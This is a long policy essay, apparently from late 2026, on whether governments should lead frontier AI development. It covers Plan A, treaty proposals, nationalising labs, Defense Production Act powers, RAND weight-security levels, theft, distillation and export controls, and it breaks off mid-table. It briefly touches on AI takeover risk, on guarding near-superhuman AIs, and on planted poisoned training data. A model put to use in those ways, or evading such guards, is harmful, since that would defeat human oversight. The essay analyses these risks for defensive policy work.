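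Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote a little of the plan, explains how it would work. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find nearly all existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would continue to train models there, under a shared limit on capability that both governments would raise at the same time. Other countries would follow the rules and get data centres, access to the AI and part of the new wealth, but they would have very little voting power.

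In the mid-2030s, the limit on AI capabilities would stop rising at about the level of the most brilliant people. Companies and governments would use AIs at that level, under heavy guard, to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

The deal would require labs to give up most of their secrets. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that frontier training centres would publish their methods and model designs, while data centres that serve customers could stay private. *Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, notes that companies would also have to open-source their algorithms. They could still compete on price and service, but investors would lose the research lead they had paid for.

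If the deal collapsed, each side could use kill switches to destroy the chips the other had added since the deal began. Neither side would then gain much by signing, building up its computing power and withdrawing.

### A treaty to halt development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, goes further in a draft treaty from November 2025. Countries would agree not to develop superintelligence, or let joint projects or private labs develop it, until it could be done safely. Plan A has a target date of 2040, but the treaty sets none. MIRI admits that the world would miss out on useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might expose sensitive information. It accepts these drawbacks because it considers a race to superintelligence far more dangerous.

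Supporters of Plan A reply that a long halt would probably break down. Astral Codex Ten cites the START nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which held for a few decades before lapsing, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. During a halt, a secret project could make progress with hidden chips, and better algorithms would make it easier to hide. A deal should therefore achieve something lasting within a decade or two.

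People who prefer a halt find Plan A's timetable reckless. In a discussion called *What's the plan for Plan A legislation?*, one commenter calls handing control to AI in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent" and sees more political momentum for a halt. Supporters of Plan A and supporters of a halt could still work together at first, because Plan A begins with a temporary stop to new training runs while governments negotiate, and either plan would require governments to locate AI chips.

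### One builder or many

| | MacAskill's project | Belfield's partnership | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds | Labs under contract to one project | One partnership, absorbing others over time | Many companies in several countries |
| Who decides | The US, with allies on major questions | The US, after consulting allies | The US and China |
| Who uses the models | Members, with restricted access for others | Users in member countries | Everyone |
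| Research methods | Secret | Secret | Public |
| China | May join, but not as a founder | Outside | Equal partner |

These differences come mainly from different fears. MacAskill and Belfield worry about races and theft, so they want a single builder with a long lead and very strong security. The AI Futures Project worries more that a handful of people will control the only superintelligence, so it wants several companies to reach the frontier together and outsiders to be able to see how they train their models.

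Publishing methods, as Plan A proposes, gives away much of what a spy would want to steal. This is acceptable only if governments know where nearly all the chips are, since the methods are much less useful without them. The plan also aims to get most improvements from larger training runs, which inspectors can see, instead of from better algorithms. If the inspections failed, however, a secret project would start with the world's published research.

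A coalition that relies on secrecy has a different weakness, because every additional member gives spies another target. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it might be almost impossible for a multilateral project to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could rule it out. MacAskill lists the same problem as a disadvantage. Belfield would keep the main clusters in the United States under American security, which helps contain the technology but leaves American allies less able to prevent a takeover.

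The coalition plans also have no convincing offer for China. MacAskill would let China buy shares, but the United States would hold a majority until members replaced the interim treaty, which they would have to do by 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever came first. Belfield would exclude China because of espionage, and would reassure it with inspections and some test results. A project that China could watch but not influence might frighten it less than a secret American one, but China would still have good reason to build its own.

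### Why the United States or China would agree

MacAskill argues that a multinational project would benefit the United States because allies would share the cost, send researchers and guarantee its chip supply. Cost-sharing looks less attractive now that four American companies plan to spend $725 billion in a single year. The chip supply is a better reason, because allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, sell to China or build a rival project.

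*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) calls for a joint project among "bridge powers" outside the United States and China, and cites the European aircraft maker Airbus as a precedent. It estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, so the bridge powers would start far behind. Belfield adds that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China, which makes it risky for them to defy Washington.

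MacAskill replies that the threats need not be very credible, because he asks so little of the United States. That is a fair point about feasibility, but asking for so little weakens the case for the project, which would give allies little protection if the United States kept nearly all the power. He thinks American leaders would accept a real sacrifice only if they expected AI to improve itself explosively, and that they are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity.

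Plan A requires more of the United States, which would accept a tie with a country that owns only about 5% of the world's AI computing power. The AI Futures Project expects American leaders to agree once they realise that they can't slow down safely while China keeps going. China would agree because it is losing the race and shares some of the same fears. In the comments on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a defender of the plan concedes that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. The plan therefore depends on the Americans being frightened enough to stop while they are ahead.

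In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman also doubts that China would accept the deal. China's leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they control, because foreign access to research could limit their armed forces and weaken the Communist Party's control. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the essay that prompted Friedman's comments, objects to how the plan would ban unsafe training methods. A majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout" would decide, so the strongest countries might use the published research to pressure the rest.

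### Slow decisions and simpler alternatives

A multinational project could be slow and badly run. MacAskill warns that bureaucracy might let competitors overtake it, or cause mistakes that lead to an AI takeover. He proposes letting the American majority settle routine matters and saving the allies' veto for major ones. This makes it slow to release a model but easy to hold one back, which is probably safer. It would work less well in an emergency that required the members to deploy something quickly, such as a defence against a cyberattack. In Plan A, a deadlock would leave the ceiling unchanged, and a government that wanted faster progress might leave.

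MacAskill has become more hesitant about his proposal since he first wrote it. He now thinks that AI's ability to speed up AI research may have a milder effect than he feared, and that companies may solve the problem of controlling AI for ordinary commercial reasons. Both would weaken the case for an emergency coalition of governments.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes a less drastic way to give other countries a stake. Companies would keep building AGI under government rules, and people and institutions around the world would buy their shares. Supporters say this would be more practical than an organisation like Intelsat if AGI is close, since stock markets and company law already exist. But selling shares distributes income more easily than control over a company. Anthropic's founders, for example, have special voting rights.

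## Whether a government could run a frontier lab

A national project, a publicly owned lab and a coalition of governments all need a state that can lawfully fund frontier AI, get the chips and keep the researchers. The United States is the best case to examine because most frontier labs are there and its government has run two technical projects of comparable size, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

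### What such a programme would cost

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars, or around $35 billion at today's prices, which is about the estimated cost of Colossus 2. But the American economy was far smaller then, so a programme's share of GDP is a better measure of the effort. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, converts the peak shares into 2025 dollars.

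| Spending in one year | Share of US GDP | Amount in today's economy |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | 0.4% | About $122 billion |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | 0.8% | About $244 billion |
| Four American companies' planned capital spending, 2026 | About 2.4% | $725 billion |

The NASA figure covers the agency's whole budget, and economic growth since mid-2025 would add a few per cent to the first two amounts.

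The four companies plan to spend three times as much this year as an Apollo-sized programme would. A government would not have to match that total, because much of the companies' equipment is not used for frontier models. Anthropic now spends about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, and an Apollo-sized budget would cover six labs spending that much.

The US government could therefore afford a frontier lab, though Congress has balked at far smaller sums for the Genesis Mission. Most other governments would struggle to pay for one alone. If a country with a $4 trillion economy, about the size of Britain's, spent the same share of GDP as the US did on Apollo, it would spend $32 billion a year, less than Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure.

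### The largest training run a project could reach

Berg and Ho estimate that a US national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That would be about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's run and 500 times the largest run known in July 2025, when they published. They assume that the government starts the project, brings private companies' AI compute into it, and has ample money and political support. They reach the figure in two ways:

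1. **From the budget.** The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, four-fifths of it on hardware, while chips improve by 30% a year for the same price. A 100-day run would then reach about 1.2 × 10^29 operations.
2. **From chip sales.** If Nvidia's sales to American buyers keep growing on trend, the country will have about 27 million H100-equivalents. Berg and Ho put a 100-day run on all of them at about 3 × 10^29 operations.

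The second result seems a little high. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, and the first method assumes that chips achieve 40% of their rated speed. On the same assumptions, the second gives:

27 million × 2 × 10^15 × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.9 × 10^29

That is still very close to the main estimate. The number of chips now looks conservative, since the five American hyperscalers alone had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. But most of those chips are used for other work, and a government that took them all for 100 days would shut down cloud services and AI products that millions of people and businesses use.

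The electricity estimate is weaker. Berg and Ho calculate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use, and that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it. However, they seem to have reduced the chips' power use to 40% of the rated level as well, although a chip running well below its peak arithmetic rate still draws most of its rated power. Without that reduction, the same figures give about 18.5 gigawatts, nearly 20 times the capacity of Colossus 2, so a project might have to spread the run over many sites.

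Berg and Ho also warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that researchers need time for trial runs at each new scale. A project would now almost certainly miss their date, because the budget method assumes three years of heavy spending and no project had begun by early December 2026. A late start would not waste the private investment made in the meantime. They estimate that pooling existing compute would give the largest project four to five times as much as it had before.

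### The people who would have to stay

The main argument against a government takeover concerns tacit knowledge, skill that people have but can't fully write down or hand over. jhallard makes this argument in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* from the perspective of someone who spent a few years doing technical work at a frontier lab.

Frontier labs don't have a settled process for training models the way steel mills do for making steel. Researchers choose many of the settings for a training run by judgement, and some runs succeed or fail for reasons nobody understands at first, so much of a lab's advantage depends on a few experienced people. They can change jobs easily, since California does not enforce non-compete agreements, and many are rich enough to care more about the purpose of the work than the pay. A government could seize the chips, copy the weights and replace the board,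 but it couldn't make researchers do their best work, and without that the model it seized would soon fall behind.

jhallard uses an invented scenario to show how this might happen. Officials force Anthropic to remove refusals that it has trained into a model. The company complies slowly, a few senior researchers leave, and reorganising their teams takes up everyone else's time. Investors then lose confidence, so the government guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats and more classified work. By the end it controls a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

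Two real cases offer some support. Senior staff who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which caught up with OpenAI. Meta recruited researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, yet jhallard writes that by early 2026 Meta had not rejoined the leading labs. But Meta is a private company with plenty of chips and money, so private companies can also find it hard to build a good team.

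American weapons research offers a partial answer, because the government has seldom employed its weapons scientists directly. It owned the main Manhattan Project sites, but the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, and the chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. Contractors still run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. A site can also keep its know-how when the contractor changes. General Electric replaced DuPont at Hanford in 1946, and most of the Los Alamos staff stayed when a new consortium took over in 2006.

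A government could do the same with AI by owning secure data centres and paying an existing lab to run them. The team would stay together, and its pay would not have to fit civil service scales. Security clearances would be a problem, since many lab employees are foreign citizens. But officials can make exceptions when they want to, as they did for the British scientists and European refugees who worked on the Manhattan Project.

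This arrangement still needs willing staff. Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building one. Those who stayed had no other American employer to build a bomb for, whereas an AI researcher who dislikes a government contract can join another lab. The Manhattan Project is therefore a much better precedent for working with a cooperative lab than for taking over an unwilling one. The project's purpose might matter too, since some of the lab employees who signed July's open letter on slowing AI down might work on a cautious state project but not on one meant to win a race.

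jhallard also thinks that researchers may lose much of their bargaining power as labs automate research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce. If it came to depend on 15 executives overseeing automated work, a government could manage it much like a defence contractor. A patient government might therefore succeed where a hasty one would fail.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

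Officials in a hurry would probably turn first to the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), it has three working parts:

- **Title I** lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work.
- **Title III** lets the government expand production through loans, purchases and subsidies.
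- **Title VII** provides for voluntary agreements with industry and a reserve of executives whom the government can call into service.

The Act also lets the government demand information from companies, and Biden's 2023 reporting rules relied on this power. The Act's definition of national defence, as quoted by the Mercatus Center, covers energy production and homeland security as well as military programmes.

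A priority order could probably move a government project to the front of the queue for chips, turbines and perhaps cloud computing. It is much less clear what one could make a frontier lab do. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the answer depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the law's ambiguities could favor either the government or the lab.

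The government's case would be strongest if it accepted the lab's usual terms and ordered a model the lab already sells. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, so a court might have to decide whether a ban on certain uses is one of those terms. An order to retrain a model would be harder to defend. jhallard notes that it is unclear whether the Act can compel a company to make a new product, and that forcing a lab to change a model's behaviour might raise constitutional questions. No court has settled these questions for AI, because the government used supply-chain law against Anthropic instead of the Act.

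The US government regularly uses Title III. In October Trump invoked it to support oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. But it would not pay for a frontier lab without Congress's approval. The Congressional Research Service reports that some of its main incentives, including purchases and subsidies, require an act of Congress if they exceed $50 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of a large data centre. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion under the Act for 2027, more than half of it for chemicals, minerals and munitions.

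Most of these powers are also temporary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from August, moved their expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. In September, Trump signed a stopgap law that extended them, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The law firm Haynes Boone explains that agencies can't issue new priority contracts during a lapse. A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

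### Seizure and purchase

Congress let the president's general power to take property under the Defense Production Act expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Berg and Ho's suggestion that a project could use the Act to requisition electricity from nearby power plants therefore seems too optimistic, although priority orders might achieve some of the same effect.

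The Supreme Court had already limited what a president can seize without a law. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in June the court ruled six to three against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had rejected such a power in 1947. In an opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when the president acts against its will.

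A president who seized an AI lab by order would probably have a weaker case than Truman, who still had a requisition law but considered it too slow to use. One possible remaining route is the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders. But the Act covers articles and materials exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme, and a general-purpose model fits that description poorly.

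Even a lawful seizure would be expensive. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation," normally market value, for property it takes for public use. Taking only the weights and code might not avoid this cost, because the Supreme Court ruled in a 1984 case involving Monsanto that trade secrets can count as property.

Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at $380 billion in February. Buying the company at that price would cost about as much as three years of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, not including any training runs. OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion equals about five years of spending at the Apollo program's share. A government could wait for prices to fall or threaten a takeover to scare investors, but threats could damage the lab it wanted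 to buy.

### What could happen quickly and what needs Congress

The table's judgements are inferences from the law and the costs, since no court has ruled on a government takeover of an AI lab.

| Form of state leadership | Could a president start it alone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Demands for information about models and compute | Yes, within weeks | The Defense Production Act's expiry date |
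| Priority orders for chips, equipment or existing models | Probably, within weeks | Lawsuits over a lab's terms of use |
| Secure, state-directed work by a willing lab | Yes, on a small scale | Money for training at the frontier |
| A new state-owned frontier lab | No | Tens of billions of dollars a year, and a team |
| Purchase or forced merger of labs | No | Compensation and departing staff |
| Seizure by presidential order | Probably not lawfully | The 1952 ruling |

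The president can thus gain considerable influence over security and access within months, especially since export controls already let officials restrict foreign use of a model. Gaining control over what the labs train would take longer, unless the labs agreed. The Cairo Review notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, so at least one member of Congress has considered going further.

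Congress could change this assessment by restoring the power to requisition property, or by funding a project at roughly the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. It could also narrow the president's options by passing the House bill's limits on priority orders. A ruling that the government can make a lab retrain a model would give a president much more control without the government buying anything.

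The evidence about people could change too. If a lab accepted close state direction, kept its senior researchers and stayed at the frontier for a year or two, the tacit knowledge argument would look much weaker. If many researchers resigned after a government order, even a well-funded project would look doubtful. The most direct evidence that a state can do it would be a national laboratory training a frontier model with a contractor's help.

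## How state leadership would affect the spread of models, chips and know-how

A president could tighten security at American labs within months, and supporters of a national project count better protection among its main benefits. But foreign spies are only one of the ways in which a dangerous capability could reach other states or groups. It can spread by five routes:

1. Outsiders steal a model's weights.
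2. Insiders pass on weights or know-how.
3. A developer publishes the weights.
4. Another lab reaches the same result independently, perhaps by training on the first model's outputs.
5. Chip sales let others train or run models of their own.

State leadership would probably help most against theft and disloyal staff. It would do less to limit publication and rediscovery, because a government has little authority over developers abroad. The US government already controls chip exports without running a lab.

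### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 study of model weights lists 38 ways to steal them, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and seizing a data centre by force. After interviewing about 30 specialists, the researchers defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to which attackers each would probably stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | Examples of what it requires |
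|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tight limits on access to the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
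| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

The most capable states can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but they can give top priority to only a handful. A lab with a model that could decide a war should expect to be the target of one of these top-priority operations.

RAND concluded that no lab could yet reach SL5 and that labs would probably need help from the national security community to do so. SL5 requires the same protection as top-secret intelligence, and some of the necessary equipment did not exist. It is also hard to maintain while selling a product, since customers reach the model through the internet. The specialists disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously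 hinder a top-priority state operation.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier labs. The draft sets out what SL5 might involve in practice. It assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The task force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

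Under the draft, each set of sensitive weights would stay inside a single building, on a network with no outside connections. A physical limit on bandwidth would slow down a thief who had beaten every other defence. For example, suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and data can leave at only one million bits a second:

16 trillion ÷ 1 million = 16 million seconds ≈ 185 days

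Guards would have about six months to notice.

### What a government could add

The clearest gap is in vetting staff. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of checks and monitoring, which they describe as the closest a private company can come to government security clearances. They leave open whether that would be enough against a foreign intelligence service. In case it isn't, they suggest classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. A government could provide all of these to several private labs without owning or directing any of them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* likewise proposes a national effort to secure American AI systems.

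Some security problems would remain whoever owned the labs. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of their protection, and chipmakers' security plans generally ignore physical attacks. Better chips would take years to design, although a large government order might persuade manufacturers to start sooner. Nobody has a reliable way to find text that an enemy has planted in training data to corrupt a model, and security clearances would not help find it.

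A national project might also have to choose between the strictest security and the largest possible training run. Berg and Ho's 2025 estimate for such a project implies a run so large that it might have to be spread over many sites. Under the draft standard, large transfers between buildings would have to travel on encrypted drives, which could make such a run impractical.

State leadership might also create more copies of the model to guard. The armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably want it on their own systems, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways thieves could gain access to a model. Government agencies can also suffer leaks, as in 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing a large collection of material on the CIA's hacking tools.

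### Where the labs stand in 2026

Outsiders have little evidence about how secure labs are, because labs keep the details of their defences secret. An essay called *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3 but gives no evidence for that rating. It says Anthropic has at least one SL4 measure, a strict list of the programs allowed to run. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of policy proposals, similarly says that most frontier companies remain vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals.

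Some labs may not meet even SL3. The speaker in an undated talk called *Security* reported that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which would fall short of SL2.

Anthropic has published the most about its plans. In February, Anthropic (2026) cited RAND's finding on SL5 and wrote that the safeguards it had once planned for far more capable models might be impossible without collective action. It replaced some firm commitments with public goals. An earlier critique, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, described Anthropic as the only company that aimed to protect its models against states, but expressed doubt that it was on track. Google DeepMind's plans at that time went no further than SL4.

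In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By 19 October it had built a prototype for doing its main research work under extreme security, mostly to measure how much productivity would be lost, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototype did not focus on physical security.

The company aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, but thinks its AI might be able to do the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The models most worth stealing could therefore exist before the defences are ready. A government could help by paying for faster work or by making labs wait for the defences, though it would face the same shortage of suitable buildings and chips.

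### One target or four

Suppose that four labs each have a 10% chance of losing their weights in a given year, and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

A single project would be safer than the four labs together only if its yearly risk of theft stayed below 34%. Its risk could be three times that of any one lab and still be below this threshold.

That threshold is probably too high, because it treats all four models as equally dangerous. If only one lab had a model capable of attacking a power grid, the relevant risk would be that lab's 10%. The labs also share software, so their risks are not independent, which lowers the threshold too. The break-even point is therefore between 10% and 34%. A theft from the merged project might also do more damage, because the thief could get the best ideas of all four teams.

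The risk of theft also grows over time. A single project with a 10% yearly risk would have a 41% chance of at least one theft over five years, and four such labs would have an 88% chance. Merging the labs would greatly reduce the risk in this example, but it would not keep the weights safe for long.

The calculation also assumes that attackers try no harder against one project than against four labs. Forethought expects a national project to draw heavier attacks, and the Manhattan Project is a precedent. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that Western journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission, and he took this secrecy as a sign that the Americans were working on a bomb.

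Soviet intelligence had at least three sources at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb. Two of them were Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist whom the British had cleared and sent to join the project, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist. Both passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and neither knew about the other's spying. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of that bomb, earlier than most American officials had expected.

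The precedent shows that a government can lose a project's central secret even under military guard, but not that several companies would have kept it better. It also doesn't prove that merging AI labs would attract many more spies, because China may already treat the leading labs as top-priority targets. In that case, a merger would barely change the attackers' effort, and having fewer sites to protect would matter more.

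In one respect, AI is harder to protect than the atomic bomb was. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but the Soviets still had to mine uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. A thief with a frontier model's weights would have a finished product and need only enough chips to run it.

### Insiders and know-how

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to intercept private conversations. They allege that he hid a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, where the company found it on 30 September, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI dismissed him and reported no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The complaint does not give a motive.

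Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force on AI, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States. According to Asianet Newsable, he did not claim that a foreign state was behind it. The charge is unproven, but it illustrates why know-how is difficult to guard. Executives reportedly discussed unpublished research and product plans in the room, so a thief could learn something useful there without access to the model weights.

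The Justice Department accused a Google engineer named Ding of taking more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for companies in China. The files allegedly described the supercomputing data centres Google uses for AI, according to Quartz's *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets*.

Carelessness can be as damaging as disloyalty. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The group used the model but is not known to have copied its weights. In March, Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

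A state-led lab could vet staff more thoroughly, watch them more closely and punish leaks more severely. It could also divide research into compartments, so that few people knew a whole method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider compartments the most important protection for know-how. However, enforcing them strictly would slow the lab somewhat, because researchers solve problems faster when they can talk freely. Los Alamos relaxed its compartments for that reason.

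Many useful security measures don't require a state-led lab. For instance, RAND's SL3 includes regular searches for hidden devices in places that hold model weights, and a company could search its meeting rooms too. State control might even spread some know-how. Many lab employees are foreign citizens, and those who failed to get a clearance or refused to apply for one would take what they knew to their next employer.

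### Published weights and the open-weight lag

Defending a leading closed model against theft matters only until someone releases an open-weight model that performs about as well. Epoch AI puts the time between the two releases, known as the open-weight lag, at about four months overall. The UK's AI Security Institute puts it at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

Suppose an American state-led lab builds a model in January that can find serious flaws in software, and keeps the weights perfectly secure. If the lag on cyber tasks stays the same, a model with similar abilities could become available for anyone to download sometime between May and August. The US government would have a few months before then to repair important systems, which could be very valuable if it used the time well.

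A government could stop its own labs from publishing weights, but not developers in other countries, and several leading Chinese labs publish theirs. A monopoly in one country would therefore delay the spread of frontier models by roughly as long as foreign publishers take to catch up. For a much longer delay, governments would need a treaty that also bound those publishers.

The gain could be longer than the lag suggests, for two reasons. First, comparisons usually cover only models that labs have released, so a lab that holds back its strongest model for several months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, has a longer lead than they show. Second, followers may be close behind partly because they learn from American models and papers. Cutting off their access to both could slow them down, but it would make little difference if they mostly depend on their own researchers and chips.

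The state would sometimes want to release models openly. Clayton warns that once developers release open models, people can use them for good or "nefarious" purposes, but the US government's Genesis Mission is producing open-weight models for science. A state-led lab might publish some of its weaker models for the same reason companies do, to get other people to build on them.

### Rediscovery and training on outputs

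Even if nobody published anything, old capabilities would become cheaper to reproduce. The earlier estimate that better algorithms halve the necessary compute every eight months gives a rough idea of how fast. South Korea's A.X K1 used about 2 × 10^24 operations, one-fiftieth of a run of 10^26. It takes between five and six halvings to close a fiftyfold gap:

5.6 halvings × 8 months ≈ 45 months

In a little under four years, a developer with a budget like A.X K1's might match a model that now takes 10^26 operations. The estimate is crude, since it extends a trend measured up to 2023 and assumes the developer learns about the improvements. A state-led lab could slow this by keeping its methods secret. But larger developers would need far less time, and just hearing that a method works can save a competitor months of failed experiments.

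A quicker way is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights and may need only an ordinary customer account. Labs can limit the number of questions per account, but RAND's specialists were very unsure how well these attacks would work or how to stop them.

Labs already face distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists it among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only misuse case in the report that involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class was one of illicit distillation. Restrictions on the company's strongest models therefore did not prevent every attempt to copy them.

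A state-led lab could check customers' identities more strictly or serve only approved organisations, which would leave distillers with fewer answers to train on. To rule out distillation completely, it would have to refuse all outside users, and the public would then get little benefit from the model. Private labs face a similar choice but have more reason to accept the risk, because they need the revenue.

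### Chip sales and export controls

The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It later tightened the rules on Nvidia's H20, as described earlier, and then allowed sales again. In January 2026 the Commerce Department also began to consider exports of the more powerful H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed under stricter limits.

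The June 2026 order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed that export control law can apply to models as well as chips. The government imposed these controls while private companies led development, so a state-led lab would add little to its legal power over chips, though it might change how the government used that power. A national project would need enormous numbers of chips, and officials could give its orders priority over foreign customers. But Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would take 25% of the revenue from H200 sales to China, which would give it a reason to allow exports.

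Changing who leads the labs would not close the gaps in export controls, such as smuggling, compute rented abroad and Huawei's own chips. The controls work best at slowing large training runs, which need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

They are much weaker against someone who has stolen or downloaded a model and only needs to run it, but a shortage of chips would still limit how many copies that person could run at once. That limit would matter for something like a large hacking campaign, which might use thousands of copies, but much less for a group that needs help with a single weapon.

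### How restrictions affect demand

Restrictions also change which models other countries choose to use. The Cairo Review argues that each increase in Washington's control over American models makes open alternatives more attractive, especially Chinese ones, because the US government can't suddenly withdraw them. A foreign company that lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 did have good reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve, but the argument is a commentator's judgement, without figures on how many users have switched.

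A state-led lab would probably make foreign governments more likely to adapt Chinese open-weight models or spend more on sovereign AI programmes, since foreign customers would be buying directly from a system that answers to the American president. But many governments also distrust Chinese models, and Beijing could tell its labs to stop publishing new ones, although it couldn't recall those already downloaded.

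A shift to open models would make misuse harder to detect. Anthropic reports that a suspected Russian espionage group used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents rewrote its malware whenever security software detected it. Anthropic could monitor the servers running the model, so it saw this activity and disrupted it. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer could have monitored its use or cut off its access.

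The US government could keep more foreign users by promising not to withdraw models without notice, but such a promise would make it harder to act quickly if a model in use abroad turned out to be dangerous.

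## How state leadership would affect agreements between rival states

A country can delay a rival by guarding its models and restricting chip sales. To keep the rival from ever building a dangerous model, it would probably need an agreement that both sides could verify. State leadership could make such an agreement easier to reach. A government that decides what its labs train can promise to stop a training run and do so without first passing a law or winning a lawsuit. It would also have fewer sites to declare.

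A state-led project would give inspectors fewer places to visit, but they would have less chance of getting in. The project might be secret, especially if the military ran it, and a rival would have good reason to see it as a weapons programme. Whether state leadership would make inspection easier or harder overall depends on the kind of project and on what inspectors would need to see.

### Catching cheats without exposing secrets

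In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe a trade-off in all arms control. An agreement has to reveal enough for each side to catch the other cheating, but not so much that inspections expose unrelated secrets. They studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and argue that two features of a technology affect how hard this trade-off is.

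1. **Distinguishability** is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether both versions come from the same production process, where states deploy them, and how fast a state can convert one into the other.
2. **Integration** is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is everywhere, inspectors who come to check one thing will see many others.

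| | Military use is easy to recognise | Military use is hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects (long-range ballistic missiles) | Possible with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) |
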